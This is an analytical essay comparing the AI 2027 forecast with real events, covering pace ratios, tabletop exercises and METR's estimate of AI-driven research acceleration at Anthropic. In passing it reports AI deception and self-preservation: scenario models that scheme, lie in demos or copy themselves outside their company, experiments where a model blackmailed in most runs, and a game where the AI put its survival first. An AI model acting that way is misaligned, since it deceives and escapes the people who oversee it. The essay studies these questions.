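Whether Mythos was early depends on which passage of the scenario it is compared with. It came several months later than Agent-1, the late 2025 model whose hacking ability the scenario describes as a side effect of training. But it came earlier than Agent-2, which in early 2027 is only a little worse than the best human hackers and can run in thousands of copies. FutureSearch cites passages about both models and says that Mythos had not reached the level at which Agent-2 might survive and copy itself outside the company. The breadth of what Mythos found makes it closer to Agent-2 as a hacker, but calling it Agent-2 would imply abilities that nobody had shown it to have.

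Claims about scheming AI are even harder to date. *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), an unsigned article from February, concludes that "adversarial scheming" arrived more than 18 months early. Its evidence includes experiments in which an AI model used blackmail in 84–96% of runs. The article compares these with Agent-4 in September 2027. But Agent-4 schemes more quietly, appearing loyal while it plans to make its successor serve its own goals. The laboratory tests seem closer to the scenario's late 2025, when Agent-1 tells serious lies in "a few rigged demos". On that comparison, the experiments were roughly on schedule. The article also counts flattery as 11 months early because it links flattery to Agent-2, although the scenario already describes Agent-1 as often flattering its users.

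The scenario predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". AI Futures Project lists this as a possible counterexample but doesn't settle whether it is one, because the prediction excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, and users were partly responsible for Grok's.

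Whether an event in a scenario counts as having happened can also depend on how broadly it is described. FutureSearch sees a parallel between the story's May 2027 episode, in which OpenBrain sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety, and the American defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a federal judge then blocked. In both, officials treat concern about safety as disloyalty. But in the story individuals lose influence inside a favoured company, while in reality the government acted against the company itself.

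An absence of events can be just as hard to interpret. In the scenario, China doesn't commit itself to the race until mid-2026 and steals nothing important until February 2027, so the scenario predicted that little would come from China by April 2026. FutureSearch nevertheless treats this lack of activity as evidence against a major Chinese role.

### Comparing events in pairs

A tracker that marks events as early or late doesn't measure their order directly. If every event came a year late, all 53 predictions would be marked late even though the events happened in the predicted order. To test the order, a reader has to compare events in pairs to see which came first. The 53 predictions form 1,378 pairs, although some pairs have only one logically possible order and many others don't matter.

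The next table applies this to four pairs, using the scenario's dates and real events up to April 2026. The Defense Production Act is an American law that lets the government direct private industry. In the scenario, officials draw up a plan to use it to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres. FutureSearch reports that in reality the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safety restrictions.

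| Earlier event in *AI 2027* | Later event in *AI 2027* | What happened by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with the leading company (late 2026) | Officials consider using the Defense Production Act (August 2027) | Same order, both early |
| Company withholds a dangerous model (January 2027) | AI automates coding (March 2027) | Same order so far |
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified (mid-2025) | Pentagon contracts with the leading company (late 2026) | Reversed: Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025 |
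| AI automates coding (March 2027) | Officials consider using the Defense Production Act (August 2027) | Reversed |

Both reversed pairs combine a technical milestone with a government action, and in both the government acted earlier than in the story. The political pair and the pair of events inside a company kept their order. Four pairs chosen by hand can't establish a rule, but they fit the idea that events with different causes are the most likely to swap order.

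A single figure for speed reveals little about the order of events. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, which is compatible with almost any order. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, found the mid-2025 predictions only about a month late, but a scenario that is a month late could still have its most important events in the wrong order.

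### What a wrong order can still reveal

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend detail partly because it makes disagreement possible. In *AI 2027* they invite readers to say publicly where they differ, so that people can later judge who was right. Lifland says the team wrote the scenario because other people spoke of an AI takeover without working out how one would happen. Somebody who says only that "AI may become dangerous and governments may respond" avoids mistakes about the order of events but gives critics nothing to correct.

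A detailed order of events can also raise a question that remains useful even if the scenario is wrong. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release to outsiders. It uses Agent-3 internally for months before releasing even a smaller version, so the British government knows nothing about it. A vaguer scenario, in which governments test powerful models before deployment, would hide this gap. A British official can check today whether an agreement covers internal use, regardless of when such a model arrives or whether China has stolen its predecessor.

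The defence works only for questions that come up on the path the author chose. An author writing about one clear leader has little reason to ask what happens if three companies automate their research within weeks of each other. Readers can find some of the missing questions by swapping two events whose order isn't logically fixed and working out what changes. For instance, if the bioweapon scare comes before the hacking scare, the regulation that Alexander hopes for may not exist when it is needed.

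## How tabletop exercises handle time

In a tabletop exercise, the order of events depends partly on competition between players, who take the roles of governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself. Each turn, the players decide what to do, and then a facilitator works out the results, moves the date forward and describes the new situation. The method comes from military wargaming. Kokotajlo and colleagues, who used it in writing *AI 2027*, compare their task to predicting a third world war, and they consider both close to impossible but worth trying.

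A tabletop exercise lasts an afternoon, or at most a few days, and every participant needs something to do. The facilitator has to fit the scenario's timeline to both constraints, whereas a writer can spend three pages on one meeting and then skip six months in a sentence.

### Choices the facilitator makes about time

The start date determines which decisions the players are too late to make. If a game starts with AI agents already loose on the internet, the players can't test whether a licensing law would have prevented this. If the game is set ten years from now, they have to invent the laws, alliances and chips of that time before they can decide anything.

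The length of a turn limits how quickly anyone can react. If each turn covers three months and spies steal a model in the first week, the company can't respond until the next quarter unless the facilitator interrupts the turn.

The facilitator also has to decide whether turns get shorter as AI speeds up research. Suppose turns cover three months and overall progress reaches five times its ordinary pace, as it does in *AI 2027* by June 2027. Each turn then contains 15 months of ordinary progress, and the human players may miss their chance to intervene. To keep three months of progress in each turn, the facilitator would have to cut the turns to about 18 days. The players could then respond to each new system, but a law that takes 18 months would need 30 turns instead of six.

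A tabletop exercise needs a way to decide what AI can do next. The facilitator can follow a published forecast, let players advance AI by investing in research, or use a story written in advance.

### Three exercises

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI Futures Project's exercise with about a dozen people. One played the American president, and another represented everybody who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll made it willing to put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Chance and the players could change how the story ended, but the forecast set how fast AI advanced. Another player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, recalled that the exercise lasted more than six hours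 and wished the facilitator had had time to work out what people's more creative strategies would lead to, instead of making quick rulings.

Intelligence Rising, which grew out of a role-play first tried in 2017, simulates an AI race between states and technology companies. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The standard version has two government teams and two company teams. Each turn covers two years, so an American election comes every two turns. In each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort before it learns what the others have done. Research moves along a "technology tree", a fixed plan of which advances lead to which. At the top of the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine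 did.

In most of these games, AI companies moved faster than governments could make policy. Cutting off chip supplies tended to slow AI down without stopping it. Countries that were behind often started a conflict to prevent a rival from deploying the most advanced AI. The facilitators offered the leading team a chance to delay deployment in almost every game, but an imminent safety concern never led a team to accept.

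RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises cover much less time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. Players act as the American president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

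The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to block any Chinese move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very hard to do both. They also wanted a response plan already in place, a fast way to analyse unfamiliar AI models, and backup systems for critical infrastructure.

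| | AI Futures Project's exercise | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time covered | A few months per turn | Two years per turn | Two meetings, a week apart |
| Playing time | Over six hours, by one player's account | About four and a half hours on average | Two hours |
| Runs | About 25 informed *AI 2027* | 43 reviewed | Four |
| What sets the pace of AI | The forecast in *AI 2027* | Players' research choices, within a fixed tree | A crisis written in advance |

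RAND has used the same short format for other crises. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play combined across players. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, the number of runs is now in the hundreds.

### An 18-month law in a four-hour game

Suppose a four-hour game covers two years in eight turns. Each turn takes half an hour to play and stands for three months. A government that wants to require a licence for large training runs would realistically need 18 months, or six turns, to pass the law. A company can train, release or withhold a model in every turn.

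| Government starts work at the beginning of | Law takes effect at the beginning of | Turns the company plays under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Turn 7 | 2 |
| Turn 2 | Turn 8 | 1 |
| Turn 3 | The end of the game | 0 |
| Turn 4 or later | After the game has ended | 0 |

A government that responds in turn 2 to something it saw in turn 1 regulates the company for only the last three months of the two-year game. If it waits another turn for more evidence, the law never takes effect during the game. The players may conclude that legislation is useless, although a real law would continue to apply after the two years.

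If the law keeps to its realistic timetable, the people playing the government could spend three of the four hours waiting for it. The facilitator may be tempted to let it pass in a single turn so that they have something to show for their efforts. The government would then legislate six times as fast as it could in reality while the company moved at its normal speed, and the players might conclude that regulators can keep up.

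A better solution is to have the bill progress in the background. The government team introduces it in turn 1, and every turn the facilitator decides whether it can still pass. Meanwhile, the team can do things that take weeks, such as issuing an emergency order or calling a foreign leader. This keeps the timing realistic, but it gives the facilitator one more thing to track.

A law that takes 18 months to pass would take six turns in the AI Futures Project's exercise, if a turn covers three months. In Intelligence Rising it would fit inside one two-year turn, so a parliament could respond in the same turn as a company. In the RAND exercise the law would need about 78 weeks and the players have one, so they can use only existing powers.

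Long turns can also make a government look idle. An Intelligence Rising team gets two policy actions every two years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the American team sometimes devoted its actions entirely to winning the next election. In the game, this leaves little or no other American policy for two years. A campaign may distract a real president just as much, but thousands of officials keep working.

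Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge designing the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The governments' slowness is therefore partly an assumption of the game, and playing it 43 times can't confirm that real governments would be slow. Their historical examples are better evidence of this. They note that car regulation took roughly a century to bring deaths down to their lowest levels, and that social media went unregulated for more than a decade.

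### Why something always happens

Facilitators have little reason to include quiet periods, because players might reasonably see little point in attending a game without a crisis. Suppose a serious AI incident has a 10% chance of happening in any three months. A realistic two-year game with eight three-month turns would then have 0.8 incidents on average, and a 43% chance of none at all (0.9⁸). If the facilitator gives the players a crisis every turn, the game has ten times as many as that rate implies.

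A steady run of crises changes how people play. A government team that has to deal with a cyberattack, a theft and a bioweapon scare in successive turns has no time for work that is slow to produce results, such as training inspectors. It also never gets the chance to see whether a problem goes away by itself.

RAND's researchers concentrate on crises because they think American policy on AGI is more likely to develop in response to particular incidents than through laws passed in advance. They may well be right, but their exercise can't test this because it starts on the day of the incident. That starting point also made the exercise likely to show that the government should have prepared earlier. The detailed list of what the players lacked is more useful than that finding. For example, they didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first or whether anyone could shut down only the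 riskiest machines.

Turn length may also help explain why no Intelligence Rising team delayed deployment. If a delay has to last a whole turn, it gives rivals two years. A real company might be willing to wait two months for another round of safety tests. The finding is still worrying, because many players knew about the risks of AI and had talked about safety during the game. Running the same decision with one-month turns would show how much of the players' reluctance came from the length of the wait.

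### Evidence about reactions and evidence about dates

Exercises are most informative about how earlier events affect people's responses to later ones. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), an earlier paper on the game that became Intelligence Rising, lists finding critical decision points among the purposes of role-play. In the RAND exercise, one such point was whether to mobilise against China in the first week, because advisers who persuaded the president to do so would struggle to ask for China's help in the second. The order in which they learn about the attack and its cause therefore matters, and it would matter just as much if the attack came in 2031. Smith and colleagues say they set the game 12 to 18 months ahead, but their summary of the scenario dates the attack to late 2025 or early 2026, which is mostly sooner than that. Their findings don't depend on which date is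 correct.

Reactions in a game are better evidence if the players resemble the people who would make the real decisions. In two of RAND's four groups, current or former senior officials played roles they knew from experience. Most Intelligence Rising games took place in Britain, the United States or other Western countries, and the players were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. The game's reports of how China behaves in an AI race are therefore mainly evidence of what Western players expect.

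How often something happens in a game is also a poor guide to its real probability. In about a third of the more recent Intelligence Rising games, China's need for chips was the main reason for its actions towards Taiwan, and it sent its military to seize the island's chip factories. The same three people ran all 43 games, helped design them and co-wrote the paper, so a mistaken assumption they shared could affect every game. They filled in written records for only 17 of the games.

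Exercises provide even weaker evidence about dates, because the organisers usually set the pace in advance. In the exercise that Adler played, superhuman AI was due by the end of 2027 because that was the date in *AI 2027*, so its arrival on schedule, even in many such games, would not make the forecast more likely to be right. RAND's later report on a biological crisis, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), recommends capabilities and response plans, such as better outbreak monitoring, that don't depend on a forecast of when the crisis will come.

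The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts because they wanted players to realise that progress might outrun their expectations. Several years later, they found that this pace had been "surprisingly more accurate" than they intended, which suggests their original medians were too late. It is little evidence that games forecast well, since the designers had chosen the pace before the players made any decisions. The games also assumed that advanced chip factories in Arizona would start production in 2026 or 2027, but by the time the designers wrote the paper they expected 2028. In a game with two-year turns, that mistake could give American companies a new supply of chips one turn too early.

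## Measuring how fast reality moves against a scenario

Once a scenario with dates is public, readers can compare its pacing with real events. AI Futures Project does this in four steps. It writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are following roughly the same course. If they are, it estimates how fast they are moving relative to the scenario and adjusts its expectations for the rest. The third step is easy to overlook, but comparing speeds means little if events have taken a different course.

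### From a pace ratio to a new date

A pace ratio compares how long events take in a scenario with how long they really took. If the world hasn't yet reached a level the scenario depicted, the grader can find the month in which the scenario passed the world's current level.

Suppose a scenario has a company's revenue double every six months, from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, but real revenue reaches only $20 billion by the end of that year. Revenue reached $20 billion after six months in the scenario and took twelve in reality, so the ratio is 0.5. Dividing the real gain in dollars by the predicted gain would give 0.33, because that calculation assumes linear growth.

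The ratio then gives a new date for anything still to come:

new date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) ÷ pace ratio

In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was moving at about 0.65 times the pace in *AI 2027*. It treated the scenario's takeoff as filling the whole of 2027, although the superhuman coder arrives only in March. January and December 2027 are 21 and 32 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, so takeoff would run from about December 2027 to May 2029, which the project describes as late 2027 to mid-2029. The takeoff would lengthen from 11 months to 17.

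This assumes the ratio stays the same. By the end of 2025, nine months after publication, a world moving at 0.65 times the scenario's pace would have covered just under six months of the story and be about three months behind. A grader looking only at 2025 can't tell whether the world would then stay three months behind, with takeoff starting in April 2027, or keep losing ground at the same rate, with takeoff starting in December 2027.

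Small errors in an early grading also lead to larger errors in the projected dates. If the graders had misjudged the world's position in the story by one month in either direction, the projected start of takeoff would have been July 2027 or July 2028.

The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would change the ratio. When it used the AI Futures Model to account for this, its estimate for takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That estimate left out AI's help with designing and making chips, which would shorten takeoff. Neither forecaster adopted the result unchanged. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was then 2029, with superintelligence about a year later, while Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a takeoff of about two years.

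### The February 2026 grading

The overall ratio combined measures that had moved at very different speeds.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion, at OpenAI | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion as of October 2025, at OpenAI | Behind |
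| Computing power | Several predictions | Mostly as predicted, though probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Rising from the start of the story | Little higher at the end of 2025 than the authors had first assumed for its start | Behind |
| METR task horizon at 80% success | A curve from the supporting model | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace | Depends on the curve |

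On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose 2.5 points, while the scenario had predicted a rise of 13. By the end of 2025 it had reached 81%, still below the scenario's prediction for the middle of the year. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 also overestimated the score, predicting 88% for the end of the year. But they underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual figure.

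Even the two financial measures give different results. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared. Its valuation took about six months to reach $500 billion, compared with about two months in the scenario, so it grew at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule.

The result for training runs is uncertain because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use. AI Futures Project's best guess was that nobody had done a much larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but it couldn't rule one out.

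The speed-up of AI software research matters most to the rest of the scenario because it drives the takeoff, but it is also the hardest to measure. It fell behind mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, which changed the starting point.

The evidence about that starting point was thin. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Anthropic's technical staff, asked later and in a different setting, gave a median estimate that AI doubled coding speed. A reader commenting under the grading pointed out that individual estimates in the documentation for one Anthropic model ranged from a 30% to a 700% speed-up. Even accurate estimates would cover only coding, not research as a whole.

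### How the averaging changes the answer

AI Futures Project grouped its predictions into categories before averaging them. The pace ratio was between 0.58 and 0.66, depending on how it combined the categories. When it aggregated the 15 predictions individually instead, it got a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The table applies the projection formula to each figure.

| Pace ratio | How it was reached | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
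|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average of categories | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 0.66 | Highest average of categories | Late November 2027 | April 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of individual predictions | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of individual predictions | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The difference comes largely from computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. If those seven averaged exactly 1, the other eight must have averaged about 0.53 to give a mean of 0.75. The project prefers to average categories because it is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and it can track capabilities directly. That reason is sensible, but the project still has to decide what counts as a category and how much each one matters.

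An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued instead that the 65% figure was too high. By the project's own estimate, it said, the speed-up of research had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the total. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's figure. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't answer the objection about research, since a company can sell a great deal of AI without improving its algorithms any faster.

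The two results for METR task horizons come from the same measurements. The story doesn't give a task horizon for each month, so the graders needed a curve from the model behind it. Reality moved at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical curve that reached the superhuman coder in March 2027, and at 0.66 times when compared with the graph the authors originally shared, which contained an error. Using this measure alone, one would project that takeoff starts in December 2026 with the first curve and almost a year later with the second.

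What counts as "on schedule" also depends on which of the project's models is used. For the end of 2026, the older model's curve gives a task horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success. A curve made by hand in the newer model, also meant to match the speed of *AI 2027*, gives about a year, which is about 17 times as long if a year has 50 working weeks. A real task horizon of three months would be well ahead of the older model's curve and well behind the newer one's.

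### Other graders and the August revision

*Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that some events were running one month behind the scenario. They were due in August, only about four months after the scenario was published, so four months of the scenario took roughly five months in reality, a ratio of 0.8. In the discussion that followed, someone applied the same ratio to the scenario's wildest events, due about January 2027, and got June 2027.

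That grader's result was higher than AI Futures Project's partly because he mostly checked descriptions of what AI products could do. In February, the project also found that most of its descriptive predictions were on pace. A description such as "agents are impressive but unreliable" fits a wider range of outcomes than a predicted score of 85%. The tracker of 53 predictions doesn't produce a ratio.

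Lifland and colleagues changed what they were grading when they produced their figure of 70–90% in August 2026. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and estimated the speed-up of research separately for public and internal models. Removing SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses, would tend to raise the average even if AI had not sped up. The change from 65% to 70–90% therefore can't be used to measure acceleration between February and August.

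Their largest error was in a survey measure of how much the public noticed AI. It lowered the ratio, even though low public attention doesn't slow AI progress. One author later agreed that the team should perhaps have left the measure out, which would have brought the projected dates forward. It still belongs in a grading of the whole story, because someone who wants to know whether voters will demand regulation needs it more than a benchmark score.

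The August review of the story's descriptions was also mixed. The early-2026 chapter, about automating coding, matched events well. The mid-2026 chapter, in which China centralises its AI research, mostly did not, although the scenario's guess that Chinese models would be about six months behind looked roughly right.

Kokotajlo used a single figure of 75%. At that speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. His other methods gave similar dates, and he moved his forecast only one month earlier to account for the grading.

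### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November, the measure that had been furthest behind the scenario seemed to overtake it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

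METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. According to findings thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

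The estimate depends on which models METR includes. It was 1.7 with only the models in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, and rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased Anthropic models. Bot Mutiny reports that it was 1.4 with models from all developers, and that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. To explain the 1.4, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

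The estimate also depends on the date at which the analyst splits the trend. In estimates Anthropic made after finishing Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 when the trend was split at the release of Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 when it was split one model later. The second split left only about two months of progress to measure, so one unusually good model dominated the result. METR had a full year of progress to measure after October 2025, so its estimate is much less sensitive to a single release.

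The contents of the index are another reason for caution. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which depends more on hard mathematics at the top end. He considers coding more relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development. That makes Anthropic's index worth watching, but a company could improve quickly at coding while the rest of AI research stayed slow.

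Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges the index covers tasks with easily checked results and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. But automating more of the research could speed progress up further.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

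METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said AI was still mainly assisting people rather than doing research independently.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had said a few months earlier. Infobae adds that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and gains for individuals overstate the gain for the company.

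The public can check little of the reasoning behind the 80%. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. thezvi notes that the removed material included the analysis of what might hold progress back. METR had seen no limit likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view had changed several times as it received more information.

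Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping, and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

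Anthropic had already published a less dramatic account in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of its risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording is consistent with a figure this close to 2, but readers could easily take it to mean something much lower, such as 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

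The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### Why 1.7 can be ahead of 1.9

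*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. This is close to the result of a simple calculation, in which AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale and so contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. The paper concluded that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

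An overall rate of 1.7 is faster than the scenario's rate at the end of 2026, even though the scenario has a research uplift of 1.9 by then. The 1.9 is a progress multiplier that applies only to the half of progress that comes from algorithms, so overall progress in the scenario runs at (1.9 + 1)/2, or 1.45 times its ordinary rate. An overall rate of 1.7 would need an algorithm multiplier of 2.4.

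Under the rule in the 2025 takeoff supplement, which allows for limited computing power, researchers would have to work more than four times as fast to make algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast, so making employees 1.7 times as productive would not be enough.

The next table applies the same conversion to other figures in METR's report, assuming that AI always causes 80% of the acceleration. The last column estimates when the scenario reached each multiplier, based on the scenario's values of 1.5 in early 2026, 1.9 at the end of that year and 10 in June 2027.

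| Total acceleration | Part caused by AI | Algorithm multiplier needed | When the scenario reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Before early 2026 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | About May 2026 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | Late January 2027 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.8 | Mid-March 2027 |

On this rough conversion, METR's central estimate puts reality about three months ahead of the scenario in October 2026, rather than five. Assuming the multiplier grew differently between the known dates would change that lead, but the uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more. If the true acceleration was below about 1.6, reality was still behind the scenario's level for the end of 2026. METR's lower figure of 1.3 and its result for all developers are both below 1.6.

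METR also compared Anthropic with its own past, whereas the scenario's multiplier compares research done with AI to the same research done without it. If discoveries were getting harder to find, progress without AI would have slowed, so METR's comparison would understate how much AI helped. If Anthropic had hired better researchers, the comparison would overstate AI's help.

Being five months ahead on this measure doesn't mean AI has the abilities the scenario gives it five months later. A car can be travelling faster than planned and still be behind schedule because it set off slowly. *AI 2027* assumed AI was already helping research more in early 2025 than its authors now think it was, so some of the progress in the story happened before the real speed-up began.

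The measures also come from different companies, whereas in the story OpenBrain leads in everything. The gradings used OpenAI's revenue and valuation but Anthropic's SWE-bench Verified score and research speed-up. Using the leader on each measure is reasonable for judging how far AI has come, but it can make progress look faster than it is at any one company.

### New forecasts for 2027

The forecasters also moved their dates earlier in the November update. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast on the team, a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

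They used several methods. The table shows the dates these methods gave for SAR and the pace ratio each date would imply for the whole period from April 2025. The ratios are measured against the scenario, which has SAR in August 2027, 28 months after publication.

| Method | Date for SAR | Implied pace ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's judgement about research in a straight line | July or September 2027 | 1.04 or 0.97 |
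| Extend the productivity gains that people report | Mid-2028 | About 0.74 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 | About 0.9 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | 1.04 or 0.88 |
| Keep only AI Futures Model runs with an AI-caused speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 | 1.27 |

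A forecast of SAR "in 2027" could mean that events run ahead of the scenario or behind it. The pace ratio will be 1.33 if SAR arrives in January and 0.88 if it arrives in December. Most of the methods give a ratio close to 1, which suggests a return to the original schedule more than it suggests that events will overtake it.

The first four methods extend a trend without allowing for AI to speed it up further, which could make their dates too late. The productivity figures may be inflated, which would make the second date too early. The two dates in the fourth row differ because one accepts those figures and the other assumes that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. Under that assumption, all the speed-up happened in the past 12 months, which makes the recent trend steeper. The methods also rely heavily on Anthropic's data, so they are likely to share any error in it.

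The last method starts with thousands of simulated futures and discards those that don't match METR's report. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of the runs had a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The remaining runs are therefore unusual, and often include AI whose research judgement already matched a typical researcher's in September. If the real speed-up has a cause that the model leaves out, those runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs were accelerating less sharply.

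Lifland and colleagues published within a week of METR's report and warned of possible errors in the modelling, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. They had not determined why their model failed to predict the speed-up. Three months earlier, they had become somewhat more confident in later dates because their methods agreed.

Some observers thought the team should have been less surprised. thezvi changed his expectations only slightly, because six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic had given a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Opus 5.5. He notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Peter Wildeford, another forecaster he quotes, stressed that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, so anyone grading a scenario from public models alone could have missed it.

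## What goes wrong when a scenario's dates miss

An author whose scenario is running late or early can move every date by the same amount, stretch the gaps between events, or rewrite the story. Moving the dates suits a single setback, such as a chip shortage that has since ended. Stretching the gaps suits a world where everything keeps running slow by the same proportion, as the pace-ratio formula assumes. Both changes keep the same story, so they work only if every event in it speeds up and slows down with AI.

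### The 2028 election in a late *AI 2027*

The table applies both repairs to *AI 2027*. The stretched version uses the pace ratio of 0.65 from the February 2026 grading. The last two rows are the same in every column because American law fixes those dates.

| Event | Original date | Moved by a year | Stretched at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | February 2028 | February 2028 |
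| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2028 | March 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | August 2028 | November 2028 |
| Committee votes on Agent-4 | October 2027 | October 2028 | February 2029 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | December 2028 | May 2029 |
| Presidential election | November 2028 | November 2028 | November 2028 |
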